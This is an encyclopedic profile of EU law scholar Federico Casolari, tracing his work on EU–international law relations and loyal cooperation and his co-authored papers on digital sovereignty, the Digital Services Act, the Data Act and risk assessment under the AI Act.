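# Federico Casolari: EU law scholar and author on AI regulation

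## Who is Federico Casolari, and what did he work on before AI?

Federico Casolari is a professor of European Union law at the University of Bologna, where he also heads the Department of Legal Studies. He became known for his work on how EU law relates to international law. Until 2021, most of his work concerned which commitments prevail, and who decides, when a country has commitments both to the EU and to the rest of the world. From that year he also wrote on digital regulation, and then on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024.

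### Posts and offices

According to the University of Bologna's *Federico Casolari* page, Casolari is a full professor who teaches EU law and EU constitutional law. He is also head of department, which in effect makes him the university's dean of law. He took over the department in May 2024, according to Bologna Business School's *Federico Casolari* page. For 2024–2026 he also chairs the Law Deans Group of The Guild, a network of 23 research universities in 17 countries. The deans work together on doctoral education and research and exchange good practice, according to The Guild's *Guild Law Doctoral Workshop Programme*.

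Casolari came to EU law from international law. UNINETTUNO's *Federico Casolari* page, from around 2013, lists him as an assistant professor of international law at Bologna who taught EU law. An undated author page at the journal Internet Policy Review lists him as associate professor of EU law. UACES's *Prof Federico Casolari* page lists him as full professor, deputy head of his department from 3 May 2018, and a member of the University Senate for 2021–2024.

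In 2012 Casolari was senior legal expert on an EU-funded project supporting judicial and legal reform in Kazakhstan, and he advised the Italian foreign ministry on a programme about small-business governance. He also helped run a course on that subject for Egyptian officials, with a later edition for Tunisians. By then he belonged to the "flying faculty" of the China-EU School of Law, and he now sits on its joint managerial committee.

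His University of Bologna page lists six current research interests: EU institutional and constitutional law, EU external relations law, the law of international organisations, and migration, environmental and disaster law, both in the EU and globally. Digital law is not among them, although the page also lists him as a member of the university's Centre for Digital Ethics.

### Some basic EU law

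The EU has only the powers that its member states give it in two main treaties, the Treaty on European Union and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Every EU law therefore needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that authorises the EU to adopt it. When a law has several aims, judges look for its "centre of gravity" to find the right article. Some powers, such as trade policy, belong to the EU alone. It shares others, such as environmental policy, with the member states, which may act as long as the EU has not.

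Most important EU legislation takes the form of regulations or directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state without a national law to implement it. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to achieve it through its own legislation.

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg makes the final decision on what EU law means. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can sue a member state there for breaking EU law, and national courts can send the Court questions. In many cases an advocate general, a member of the Court who takes no part in the judgment, first publishes an opinion on how the judges should rule. The judges can disagree, and some of Casolari's best material comes from cases in which they did.

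Since the 1960s the Court of Justice has held that the treaties created a legal order separate from both national law and the general international law under which the states signed them. Lawyers call this the autonomy of the EU legal order. As Casolari wrote in *Leale cooperazione tra Stati membri e Unione europea* (2020), a monograph on loyal cooperation between the member states and the EU, this legal order still includes the international rules that bind the EU, and the treaties commit the EU to observing international law strictly. Autonomy means that EU law, as the Court interprets it, determines the conditions under which those rules become part of the EU legal order.

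### How international law gets in

Casolari examined those terms in his 2008 monograph on the incorporation of international law into the EU legal order. The rules it covers come from treaties that the EU has concluded itself, from custom, and from "mixed agreements", which the EU and its member states sign together because the subject falls partly within the powers of each. In a review of the book, *Federico Casolari, L'incorporazione del diritto internazionale nell'ordinamento dell'Unione europea*, Martinico called it a valuable attempt to treat this very diverse phenomenon as one. Martinico also noted that the book covers only the "first pillar", the part of the EU that dealt with the market and related policies before the Lisbon Treaty merged the pillars in 2009. Foreign and security policy was outside that pillar.

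The case law starts with *Haegeman* (1974), in which the Court held that an association agreement with Greece became an integral part of Community law when it entered into force, even though it was a mixed agreement. Casolari argues that once a mixed agreement is part of EU law, it has to be enforced centrally, and that the Court claims this role even for matters that EU legislation does not fully cover. A treaty that states signed in their own name thus also becomes EU law, and the Commission and the Court oversee compliance with it.

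Ireland found this out in the MOX Plant case. In 2001 it began arbitration against the United Kingdom under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. It feared radioactive pollution of the Irish Sea from a plant at Sellafield, on the north-west coast of England, which made nuclear fuel from mixed oxides of uranium and plutonium. Under international law this was an ordinary step, since both countries were parties to the convention, which provides for arbitration.

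The Commission took Ireland to the Court of Justice and won, on 30 May 2006. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The EU is a party to the convention alongside its member states, so the convention is a mixed agreement.
2. The provisions of a mixed agreement that fall within the EU's powers are part of EU law. The Court found that this was true of the rules on marine pollution on which Ireland relied.
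3. Ireland was therefore asking an outside tribunal to interpret and apply EU law in a dispute with another member state, as the United Kingdom then was.
4. What is now Article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids this. Member states undertake to settle disputes about the treaties only by the methods in the treaties, which here meant going to the Court of Justice.

Ireland also breached its general duty to cooperate with the EU institutions by not informing and consulting them before it started the arbitration. That duty is procedural, and contacting them first might have partly met it, whereas the obligation in step 4 is an outright prohibition.

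So the same convention gave Ireland a right to arbitrate when read as international law, but not against another EU member when read as EU law. The EU's own highest court drew this line between the two legal orders. Its judgment barred Ireland, as a member state, from using what the convention offered, but did not change the convention itself or its meaning for countries outside the EU.

Casolari published an essay on the case in French in 2009, with the word "intersystemic" in its title, meaning that it concerned the relation between legal systems. In the 2020 book, he is cool toward the judgment. Although it restricts what states may do internationally, he thinks the Court was mainly concerned with an internal matter, protecting its own role from rival tribunals. That seems right, because the Court's reasoning described above depends entirely on who may interpret EU law, not on who was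 right about the Irish Sea.

Casolari has since returned to disputes between member states in *Il (possibile) ruolo del diritto dell'Unione europea nella soluzione delle controversie tra Stati membri*, which starts from the one between Slovenia and Croatia and considers what role EU law might have in settling them. The 2020 book had already outlined an answer. EU member states owe each other loyalty even when a dispute has no immediate link to EU law, such as one over a border or over a refusal to let another country's head of state in, because a diplomatic rupture could damage the working of EU law.

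### Reading EU law in the light of treaties

In 2011 and 2012, Casolari wrote about the doctrine of consistent interpretation. Under this doctrine, a court that finds a conflict between an EU law and an international treaty can interpret the EU law to fit the treaty, as far as the law's wording allows. UNINETTUNO lists the titles of an Italian article on the Court's first, "difficult" attempts at reading treaties in the light of other international rules, and an English chapter on giving "indirect effect" to international law. The effect is indirect because the treaty influences how the EU law is interpreted but does not invalidate it.

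The 2008 *Intertanko* case illustrates the doctrine's effect. Tanker owners challenged an EU directive on pollution from ships, arguing that it conflicted with MARPOL, the international convention on that subject. All the member states were parties to MARPOL, but the convention did not bind the EU, so the Court refused to test the directive's validity against it. The Court still held that it had to take MARPOL into account when interpreting the directive, based on good faith and the duty of cooperation between the EU and its members.

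For Casolari this is a rare and welcome case of loyalty running from the EU towards its member states. It may have been an isolated case. In 2011 the Court ruled on a challenge by airlines to the directive that brought aviation into the EU's emissions trading scheme. The airlines relied on the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which again bound every member state but not the EU. The Court again refused to test the directive's validity against the convention, and this time it did not mention consistent interpretation, though Advocate General Juliane Kokott had recommended it. In 2012 Casolari accepted that there may have been no real conflict for interpretation to resolve, but he still found the difference between the two rulings hard to explain in theory.

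### Sincere cooperation

The duty to consult that Ireland neglected comes from Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the EU and its member states to respect and assist each other in carrying out tasks that flow from the treaties. The states must take all appropriate measures to fulfil their EU obligations and refrain from anything that could jeopardise the EU's objectives. Lawyers call this principle sincere cooperation, loyal cooperation or loyalty. Casolari traces it to good faith in international law, the loyalty that holds federations together, and the EU's need for its law to take effect everywhere, and he declines to rank these sources.

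In the title of a 2012 paper, he asked whether this principle was a "master key" for EU external representation. External representation covers how the EU negotiates and concludes treaties and presents its position in international bodies. This is a practical problem because the EU often shares these tasks with its member states, and many international organisations admit only states.

He traces how the duty grew through the Court's judgments, both there and in the later book. At first the Court asked states and EU institutions to cooperate closely in negotiating and carrying out mixed agreements, which meant informing and consulting each other. In 2005 it ruled against Luxembourg and Germany, which had ratified bilateral treaties on inland waterway transport after the EU had decided to negotiate its own treaty on the subject. The Court referred to close cooperation "if not" a duty to abstain,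 and did not examine whether the bilateral treaties had actually harmed the EU.

The next case concerned Sweden, which in 2005 had proposed adding the chemical PFOS to the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, another mixed agreement. The member states had discussed the idea in a working group of the Council, where their governments meet, and had put off a decision. Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro thought that the EU had no formal position yet and that Sweden should have waited a reasonable time for one. He added that states must not be trapped in a process that never ends. In its 2010 judgment, the Court went further and found that a common strategy already existed and that Sweden had breached its duty of loyalty by breaking away from it. The Court did not indicate how long a state would have to wait.

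Casolari objects to this on several grounds. An informal understanding in the Council is now enough to silence a member state, even when the EU is stuck and the state is pursuing strong environmental protection, which is also an EU goal. The Court does not mention proportionality, the requirement that a restriction go no further than its purpose needs. And if a state must hold back as soon as the EU begins to deliberate, shared powers start to look very much like exclusive ones, which is not how the treaties divide them.

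Casolari also complains that the duty of loyalty falls mostly on the member states. When the Commission sued Greece for sending its own proposal to the International Maritime Organization, Greece replied that the Commission had refused even to put the proposal on the agenda of the relevant EU committee. The Court held in 2009 that even if the Commission had breached its duty, Greece was not entitled to act alone. That makes sense as a rule against self-help, but a member state has far fewer ways to enforce loyalty against the Commission than the Commission has against a member state. Casolari therefore gave a qualified no to the question in his title, whether loyalty could be the "master key" to external relations. The Court had made it a basic tool in that field but had said too little about what the institutions owe in return.

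Other legal scholars read the cases less severely. Christophe Hillion thought the Court in the MOX Plant judgment accepted many voices as long as they spoke the same language. Casolari replies that the language always turns out to be that of the EU institutions. Peter Van Elsuwege regards the inland waterway cases as proof of how flexible the principle is. *Disciplining Member States*, an article on the same case law, is closer to Casolari's view. It argues that the high stakes of uncoordinated action abroad may justify strict duties, but that such duties need a better explanation and justification. Casolari concedes that the EU had to assert itself vigorously in external affairs to have any influence there. He objects to the balance, and the Swedish case is good evidence for his view, because the only position on offer was a postponement.

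### Disasters, crises and the 2020 book

Alongside this work, Casolari took part in a two-year project on the law of international disaster response. The project led to a 2012 book, for which he wrote a chapter on the EU's disaster response outside its borders. The subject is connected to the rest of his scholarship because the EU and its member states both act in disaster relief, often in a hurry, and it matters a good deal which of them has the power to do what.

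Casolari also points out that EU law has no single definition of a disaster. The decision that set up the EU's civil protection mechanism, through which countries send each other rescue teams and equipment, defines the term differently from the regulation on the EU's Solidarity Fund. The word "crisis" hardly appears in the treaties, yet calling a situation a crisis can open the way to emergency measures for a state facing a sudden influx of migrants, financial help after a natural disaster, or exceptions from ordinary EU rules. He distrusts the word for that reason. In his view, talk of a "refugee crisis" served to justify security-minded emergency measures that the actual numbers did not always warrant.

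Casolari also edited *The EU after Lisbon* (2014) with Lucia Serena Rossi, who directed the Bologna series in which his 2020 book appeared. The 2014 book's subtitle presents a choice between amending the existing treaties and coping with them. One chapter, by Leonard Besselink, deals with the Fiscal Compact, a budget treaty that most member states concluded outside the framework of EU law during the euro crisis.

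Casolari's 2020 monograph examines loyalty and crisis together. He finished it in September of that year, during the Covid-19 pandemic and after the euro crisis, the migration disputes, the conflict over the rule of law in some central and eastern European states, and Brexit. He argues that these events produced a "law of crises" in which governments prefer informal instruments and make agreements outside the EU's institutions, so it becomes unclear whether the EU or its member states are responsible. His example of the damage is the 2016 EU–Turkey Statement on migration, which he sees as a dismantling of the EU system from within, helped by the EU institutions, rather than a state's departure from that system.

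Casolari argues that loyalty can bring such arrangements back towards EU law. A treaty that states make among themselves in an emergency must not conflict with EU law and should strengthen it if possible. If a state invokes an emergency to set EU rules aside, EU law still allows a review of how this affects the EU's objectives. Loyalty can also support new forms of coordination where the EU has limited formal powers, as happened during the pandemic, though that coordination was somewhat disorganised and relied heavily on non-binding texts. He developed this work in a 2023 article on how loyalty interacts with solidarity, the treaty principle behind mutual help in fields such as asylum, energy supply and disasters.

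Casolari criticises the Court of Justice's expansive reading of loyalty but, in some tension with this, wants the principle to reach even further in a crisis, into agreements that states have deliberately put outside the EU's framework. He tries to resolve the tension by treating loyalty as a method as well as a rule, which obliges the EU and its member states to weigh the interests at stake within the limits of the treaties. Otherwise, he argues, the principle risks becoming a "tyrant" over the member states' rights, a word he borrows from the Italian Constitutional Court. He suspects that the Court of Justice now cites loyalty less often partly to avoid facing the duties that loyalty places on the EU itself.

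The book ends by proposing small changes to Article 4(3). The EU and its member states would assist each other "taking into account" the two preceding paragraphs of the article, which protect the powers and national identity of the states. The words "in particular" would introduce the list of state duties, to show that the list is incomplete and that the EU has duties too. States would have to abstain from harmful measures only "where necessary", which would add the proportionality test that Casolari had found lacking in the Swedish case. He thought it very uncertain that the treaties would be revised soon. In *Per una vera Unione di diritto* (2025), the first of his five priorities for the EU legal order was to make the most of existing treaty law.

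## How did he come to write about digital regulation, and with whom?

Casolari finished his book on loyalty in September 2020. His first publication on digital regulation seems to be a paper on the EU's "digital sovereignty", which the journal Internet Policy Review received in December 2020 and published on 30 September 2021. He was one of its six authors, and the other five worked at Oxford. Some catalogues omit his name, but the journal's *News and Research articles on EU values* page lists him third, after Huw Roberts and Josh Cowls and before Jessica Morley, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi.

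### Digital sovereignty

EU leaders use "strategic autonomy" to mean being able to protect the EU's interests and values without depending on others. Digital sovereignty is roughly the same aim applied to data, infrastructure, platforms and AI. But the EU institutions had never settled on a definition of digital sovereignty. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues point out in *Safeguarding European values with digital sovereignty* (2021) that officials spoke of "establishing", "retaining", "defending" and "achieving" it, so it was unclear whether the EU already had it.

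The authors define digital sovereignty as "a form of legitimate, controlling authority" over data, software, standards, services and other digital infrastructure. Control is the ability to influence something and to correct it when it deviates. It comes in degrees, and its holders can pool or transfer it. A rule or institution is legitimate when the people it addresses believe that it arose and operates by a generally accepted process. To assess the EU's legitimacy, they look at how much say citizens have, how well decision-making works and whether the results serve the public.

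This definition does not require a state, so the EU can hold digital sovereignty, and in principle a company can too. That makes the definition useful for describing the power of Apple or Google. But if legitimacy depends largely on what people believe, a company could become legitimate if its users trusted it enough. The authors see this as a danger, because such a company could more easily resist regulation.

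To find out what the EU institutions meant by "digital sovereignty", the authors searched the websites of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council for pages from the year ending 10 March 2021 that mentioned the term. They got 238 results, removed the duplicates and read the remaining 180 by hand. Five policy areas came up most often.

| Policy area | Pages | Examples of EU measures | Weaknesses the authors found |
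|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging technologies | 42 | Microchip and supercomputer programmes, AI strategy | Far less investment than in the US and China |
| Digital infrastructure | 34 | Gaia-X cloud project, broadband funding | Gaia-X is not a cloud provider, and Amazon and Google helped set it up |
| Data governance | 33 | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Slow, small fines and under-resourced national authorities |
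| Cybersecurity | 24 | Common standards and certification | Control also depends on international rules |
| Platform power | 13 | Proposed Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act | Not yet law, and unlikely to be enough |

The page counts are only a rough guide to the EU's priorities, because the authors counted a prominent politician's speech once for every page that quoted it. They reasoned that such speeches shape policy.

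Their best evidence that regulation alone would not be enough comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. At least 19 member states relied on Apple and Google for the exposure-warning function in their contact-tracing apps. Governments could decide what counted as a risky contact and what people should do after a warning. The companies decided which phones the system worked on, how it worked and how long it would be available, and they could in principle have switched it off. The authors doubt that the two proposed acts on platforms would have changed this. They conclude that the EU also needs its own infrastructure and industry.

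They also find the EU's legitimacy lacking. Citizens cannot directly vote out an EU government, and the five biggest American technology companies reportedly spent €19 million on lobbying the EU in 2020. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission also settle many laws in "trilogues", largely closed meetings that the treaties do not mention.

The paper calls for the EU to agree on a definition and to pass more laws that reach beyond its borders, as the GDPR does. It also calls for support for European technology companies, but expresses caution about governments picking "national champions", which disappointed in the 1980s. To strengthen legitimacy, it suggests more transparency and involving citizens in designing policy, though these suggestions are rather vague compared with the diagnosis. Further measures would arguably need a better division of powers between the EU and its members,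 and therefore treaty change, according to the paper.

This subject suited a specialist in EU external relations law, which governs how the EU and its member states deal with other countries and international organisations. The GDPR binds companies outside the EU that want to do business in it. In the *Schrems* cases, the Court of Justice restricted transfers of personal data to other countries and struck down arrangements that the Commission had approved. As in the MOX Plant case, the Court was deciding the terms on which the EU deals with the outside world.

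The paper is less concerned with the member states than Casolari's earlier work was. One of its examples of EU control is a regulation that stops states from requiring companies to store non-personal data on their territory. The authors treat this as a gain, whereas in 2020 Casolari complained about how much the EU asked its members to give up in the name of loyalty.

### Floridi's group at Bologna

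The link to Oxford was probably Floridi, a philosopher known for his work on information and digital ethics. On 25 January 2021 the University of Bologna announced Floridi's appointment as a professor, which Casolari's department, Legal Studies, had approved. The journal had received the sovereignty paper seven weeks earlier, so the two men may have been working together before the appointment. But the authors must have revised the paper heavily after submitting it, since its web references run to March 2021, and Casolari could have joined them at that stage.

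Floridi directs the Centre for Digital Ethics in Bologna's Department of Legal Studies. Its *Members* page describes a degree due in May 2022 as still to come, so the centre was running by spring 2022 at the latest. The page lists Floridi, an administrator and five researchers, whose subjects include AI in public health, bias, accountability and decentralised finance. Casolari is now a member but is not on this list.

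*Floridi to Lead New Digital Ethics Center at Yale* reported in January 2023 that Floridi had accepted a post as the center's founding director. It began with a research team of five, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*. Floridi gave up his Oxford chair but kept the one at Bologna, according to the biography on his *Press* page, and the separate Centre for Digital Ethics still names him as its director. He continued to publish with Casolari after the move.

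### Auditing under the proposed AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By November Casolari had co-written *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) with Jakob Mökander, Maria Axente and Floridi. It covers the two main ways the proposal would make companies comply. Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider would have to check, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the law's requirements. The provider would also need a plan for monitoring how the system performs in use.

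The authors argue that the proposal would in effect create a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, although it does not use that term. They list seven points that need amendment or clarification. The main ones are that vague concepts need criteria an auditor can verify, and that stronger safeguards are needed where providers assess themselves, since a company has an interest in passing its own test.

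The final AI Act still lets providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists, so the concern still applies. The Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, that the 2021 proposal lacked, so the paper is out of date on that point.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers online intermediaries, from internet access providers to social media, and imposes more duties on larger services. The heaviest duties apply to "very large online platforms", which reach more than 10% of the EU's population. Turillazzi, Taddeo and colleagues (2023), with Casolari as the last of four authors, reviewed the debate about the Commission's December 2020 proposal in *The digital services act*. They found 80 publications and read 13 in full, but their search ended in April 2021, only four months after the proposal.

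They sort the problems into four areas:

- **Harmonisation:** national authorities would do most of the enforcement, so the same rules could work differently from country to country.
- **Illegal content:** platforms might remove too much in order to be safe. What is illegal also varies, since defaming a religion is an offence in Italy and Poland but not in France or Denmark.
- **Liability:** the proposal exempts platforms that do not know about illegal content, but leaves it to other EU and national laws to determine when a platform is liable.
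- **Consumer trust:** the proposal does not do enough about manipulation through targeted advertising, and one of its tests relies on what an "average" consumer would believe without explaining how to establish that.

The authors also recommend supplementing legislation with "soft ethics", Floridi's term for asking what a company ought to do beyond what the law requires.

The paper's legal analysis is uneven. The authors correctly explain in one passage that Article 7 of the proposal does not oblige platforms to monitor for illegal activity, but write in another that it does. Much of the argument comes from the reviewed literature, especially one academic article and the campaign group European Digital Rights, and it is often hard to tell which views are the authors' own.

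The final Digital Services Act came out before the paper on its proposal did. Floridi (2022) announced the paper as forthcoming on 27 October 2022 in *The Digital Services Act*, a message to a mailing list. The final act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on the same day, according to van Hoboken, Quintais and colleagues (2023) in *Putting the Digital Services Act into Practice*. The paper appeared in its own journal the following March, still as a study of the proposal. The final act gave the Commission sole power to enforce the special duties of very large platforms, which addresses part of the complaint about national enforcement. It also banned platforms from targeting advertisements at children through profiling, or at anyone through profiling based on sensitive data such as health or religion. The worry about differing national definitions of illegal content still applies.

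### The Data Act and smart contracts

Casolari is the first author of two papers on the Data Act, an EU regulation on who may use data, including data from connected devices. Under the Commission's February 2022 proposal, users could require the company holding such data to share it with a third party, free of charge to the user. Public bodies could also demand data in cases of exceptional need.

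The Commission hoped that smart contracts would make these transfers easier. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out an agreement automatically when certain conditions are met. In *How to Improve Smart Contracts in the European Union Data Act* (2023), Casolari, Taddeo and colleagues identify five difficulties with this plan. Their co-author Aina Turillazzi was studying decentralised finance, which relies on smart contracts, at the Bologna centre.

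The first difficulty is that the proposal requires smart contracts to be safely stopped or interrupted, yet they are designed so that no one can tamper with them. The parties could sign an ordinary contract as well, but that defeats the purpose of a smart one. Programmers could write the remedies of contract law into the code, but legal language is hard to translate. They could also build in a way to redirect transactions to a new version, but then developers might change the agreement without the parties knowing.

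Some smart contracts also need "oracles", which supply information from outside the blockchain. An insurance contract, for instance, may need to know how much damage a storm did. The proposal does not cover what happens if that information is wrong, or explain how to make the programs robust. A third of the money raised by The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, was stolen in an attack, and recovering it took a controversial change to the Ethereum blockchain. The fourth problem is privacy, because contracts on a public blockchain are visible to others and almost impossible to amend.

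On the fifth difficulty, enforcement, Casolari returns to his earlier work. The proposal does not explain how smart contracts would fit into national legal systems or how courts would settle disputes about them. Casolari and his co-authors connect this to "procedural autonomy", the doctrine that each member state decides how people can enforce their EU rights where there are no EU rules. The doctrine rests on sincere cooperation, but they think the EU is leaving too much to its members, which would have to find their own solutions and might choose different ones. They suggest that the Commission publish a legal analysis like the one in which the Law Commission concluded in 2021 that the law of England and Wales could accommodate smart contracts without new legislation.

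The Data Act has been in force since 11 January 2024, so the article numbers and some of the wording in this six-page paper are out of date. The final version still requires that smart contracts for data sharing can be safely stopped, so the main technical difficulty remains.

The second paper, *The EU Data Act in context* (Casolari, Floridi and Buttaboni, 2023), compares the Commission's original proposal with the positions that the Parliament and the Council later took. It describes the EU's approach to data as based on values and derived from the aim of strategic autonomy. It identifies both innovations and shortcomings in the act, and looks for possible synergies and conflicts with American and Chinese rules on data from connected devices. The university's repository credits both Casolari and Floridi with writing the original draft. Of the joint papers up to 2023, this is the closest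 to Casolari's older interest in how EU law relates to the rest of the world.

### Co-authors and students

Casolari wrote later papers on AI risk and generative AI with additional legal scholars. One was Claudio Novelli, a researcher at the Bologna centre. According to the University of Bologna, Novelli studied law there and took doctorates at Bologna and Luxembourg. The table lists Casolari's main co-authors on digital subjects.

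| Co-author | Field | Institution | Subjects of joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luciano Floridi | Philosophy and digital ethics | Yale and Bologna, formerly Oxford | Digital sovereignty, auditing, Digital Services Act, smart contracts, Data Act, AI risk, generative AI |
| Mariarosaria Taddeo | Digital ethics | Oxford | Digital sovereignty, Digital Services Act, smart contracts, AI risk |
| Claudio Novelli | Legal theory and AI ethics | Bologna | AI risk, generative AI |
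| Antonino Rotolo | Philosophy of law | Bologna | AI risk |
| Philipp Hacker | Law and digital technology | European University Viadrina | Generative AI |
| Giorgio Spedicato | Intellectual property law | Bologna | Generative AI |

Digital regulation takes up a small part of his teaching. The University of Bologna lists 35 recent dissertations and theses that he supervised, and two are about the AI Act. One examines the Act's effect on the satellite industry through the operator SES. The other, in Italian, places the Act between digital sovereignty and the "Brussels Effect", the EU's ability to set rules that companies and governments elsewhere follow. Two more deal with recommender systems and the protection of children online. Most of the rest cover his older subjects, such as asylum, trade agreements and the EU's constitutional disputes.

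## What do the AI papers he co-wrote say about risk and liability?

Two of Casolari's joint papers argue that the AI Act misjudges how risky particular uses of AI are. A third covers, among other things, who should pay when generative AI causes harm. The papers rely on drafts of several laws, some of which the EU has since changed or dropped.

### The four risk tiers

The AI Act places stricter duties on AI systems that it treats as riskier.

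| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, inferring emotions at work or school | Ban, with narrow exceptions |
| High | Safety components of medical devices, recruitment tools, systems for asylum cases | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output |
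| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Voluntary codes of conduct |

A system's tier depends mostly on its field of use. General-purpose AI models have separate rules because they have no single field.

In *Taking AI risks seriously* (2023), Novelli, Casolari, Rotolo, Taddeo and Floridi objected that the field in which an AI system is used is a poor guide to how dangerous that system is. They developed the point at length in *AI Risk Assessment* (2024). The university's record credits Casolari, Rotolo and Floridi with drafting the 2024 paper.

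Casolari and his co-authors criticise the AI Act for treating rights like technical standards, which a product either meets or fails. They argue that lawmakers have decided in advance how to balance values such as public safety and privacy, regardless of the circumstances in which someone uses the system. As a result, the rules may be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. Excessive strictness can harm rights too, since AI may serve values such as health and safety.

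### Building a risk scenario

The authors begin with a simple idea of risk, which they find in the Act:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{hazard}}{\text{safeguards}}$$

Adding safeguards reduces risk. Casolari and his co-authors compare the AI Act's risk tiers to a principle in British safety law that requires companies to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. But neither the principle nor the Act includes a way to tell when that point has been reached.

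For a finer measure of risk they turn to climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change breaks risk down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and Simpson and other climate researchers added response in 2021. The 2024 paper applies these four "determinants" to software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

- **Hazard** is the source of possible harm, such as an opaque model or outdated training data.
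- **Exposure** covers what the system could harm, including defendants, equality and the right to a defence.
- **Vulnerability** is whatever makes harm more likely or worse for those exposed, such as poverty, or judges who do not understand the software.
- **Response** means existing protections, such as human oversight or a rule against using postcodes that stand in for ethnicity.

Each determinant has "drivers", the individual factors behind it, which can interact in several ways. Drivers aggregate when they arise independently but add to the same overall risk, as when a system harms both asylum seekers' privacy and their right to asylum. They compound when their combination has an effect of its own, as when unrepresentative data is combined with a model that fits its training data too closely. They cascade when one triggers another, as when an opaque model becomes unpredictable and then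 hard to manage.

Casolari and his co-authors also count risks from outside the AI system. For example, if an AI tool misdiagnoses skin cancer, outdated liability law can leave the patient worse off. Regulation also brings risks, because banning a system gives up its benefits and its replacement may be worse.

An assessor then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and looks up the risk tier in a five-by-five grid. Serious harm with a likelihood above 60% falls into the unacceptable tier. But major harm with a likelihood below 20% counts only as limited risk, which under the Act would mean little more than a duty of transparency. That seems much too lenient for a 15% chance of, say, wrongful imprisonment. Casolari and his co-authors accept that others might fill in the grid differently.

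Casolari and Rotolo wrote the part of the short paper that applies the model to large language models. In that part, the hazards include poor training data, and the exposed values include copyright and privacy.

### The proportionality test

The grid gives only a provisional tier. The next step is a three-part proportionality test from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. A restriction must promote some value (suitability), and no equally suitable option may interfere less with other values (necessity). Finally, the more a restriction harms one value, the more important it must be to satisfy the other (proportionality in the narrow sense).

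The authors express the last part as a formula:

$$W_{x,y} = \frac{I_x \cdot W_x}{C_y \cdot W_y}$$

Here *x* is a value that the AI system serves, such as safety, and *y* is a value that it threatens, such as privacy.

- $I_x$ is how much the tier's restrictions interfere with *x*.
- $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the abstract weights of the two values, meaning their importance apart from the case.
- $C_y$ is how important it is to protect *y* in this scenario.
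- $W_{x,y}$ is the resulting weight of *x* relative to *y*.

The interference scores are 16 for the unacceptable tier, 4 for high, 2 for limited and 1 for minimal. The other quantities use the same four numbers. Casolari and his co-authors suggest that a result between 1 and 4 is acceptable and that any result outside that range means the tier needs to change.

In their worked case, the software that predicts reoffending is in the unacceptable tier, so $I_x$ is 16. The software serves safety, which has an abstract weight of 4, but threatens the principle of criminal culpability, which has an abstract weight of 4 and a concrete importance of 4. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, which is just inside the range, so the ban stands.

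The authors stop there, but the same inputs give a result for every tier:

| Tier | Interference | Result | Within 1 to 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 16 | 4 | Yes |
| High | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Limited | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Minimal | 1 | 0.25 | No |

So the formula doesn't settle the most important choice, since both banning the software and allowing it with safeguards would satisfy it. The May 2023 draft banned such software. The final Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, and treats other tools for predicting reoffending as high-risk. Alexy's necessity test could settle the choice, since under it the high-risk tier is preferable if safeguards protect defendants as well as a ban does, but Casolari and his co-authors do not apply it to the case.

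The upper limit of 4 is also hard to justify. Casolari and his co-authors say a result above 1 means that the value the system serves outweighs the one it threatens. For Alexy, that would count against the restriction. They could answer that safety law accepts costs above the benefits unless they are grossly disproportionate, but they do not explain why costs become grossly disproportionate at 4 rather than at 2 or 10.

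The paper also contains slips that make the method harder to follow, though they don't change the arithmetic. Two of its sample calculations use the number 8, which is not on the scale. The worked case calls the score of 16 "high-risk", although 16 belongs to the unacceptable tier, and it switches from safety to legal certainty partway through.

### Three uses, and what the EU adopted

The authors propose three uses for the method:

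1. **Implementing the Act.** The AI Office, a body within the Commission, could set the main drivers for each field and the abstract weights. National authorities would assess individual scenarios, and the same system could fall into different tiers in different settings.
2. **Contesting a high-risk label.** A company could show that its system poses no significant risk even though it belongs to a high-risk field.
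3. **Managing risk internally.** A company could use the method for the risk management system that Article 9 of the Act requires for high-risk AI.

They consider the first use the least feasible, because the Act follows the model of product safety law and was nearly finished. It would also let countries reach different results, though they reply that the Commission would supervise the assessments and the Court of Justice would make the final decision. This still gives national authorities considerable freedom, whereas Casolari's paper on smart contracts criticised the EU for leaving too much to member states.

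The second use comes closest to the final law. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed field is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the Act sets conditions for this exemption and does not require anyone to weigh one right against another. The paper also assigns the second and third tasks to "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems. The final Act assigns both to providers, which develop the systems or sell them under their own name.

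Some deployers of high-risk AI must assess its effect on fundamental rights. They include public authorities and companies that use it to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act. The authors suggest that the proportionality test could help with this assessment.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because technical standards are late. The amendment simplifies registration for systems that use the Article 6(3) exemption and requires the AI Office to produce a questionnaire template for the rights assessment. It also bans AI systems that make sexual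 images of real people without their consent, subject to certain conditions.

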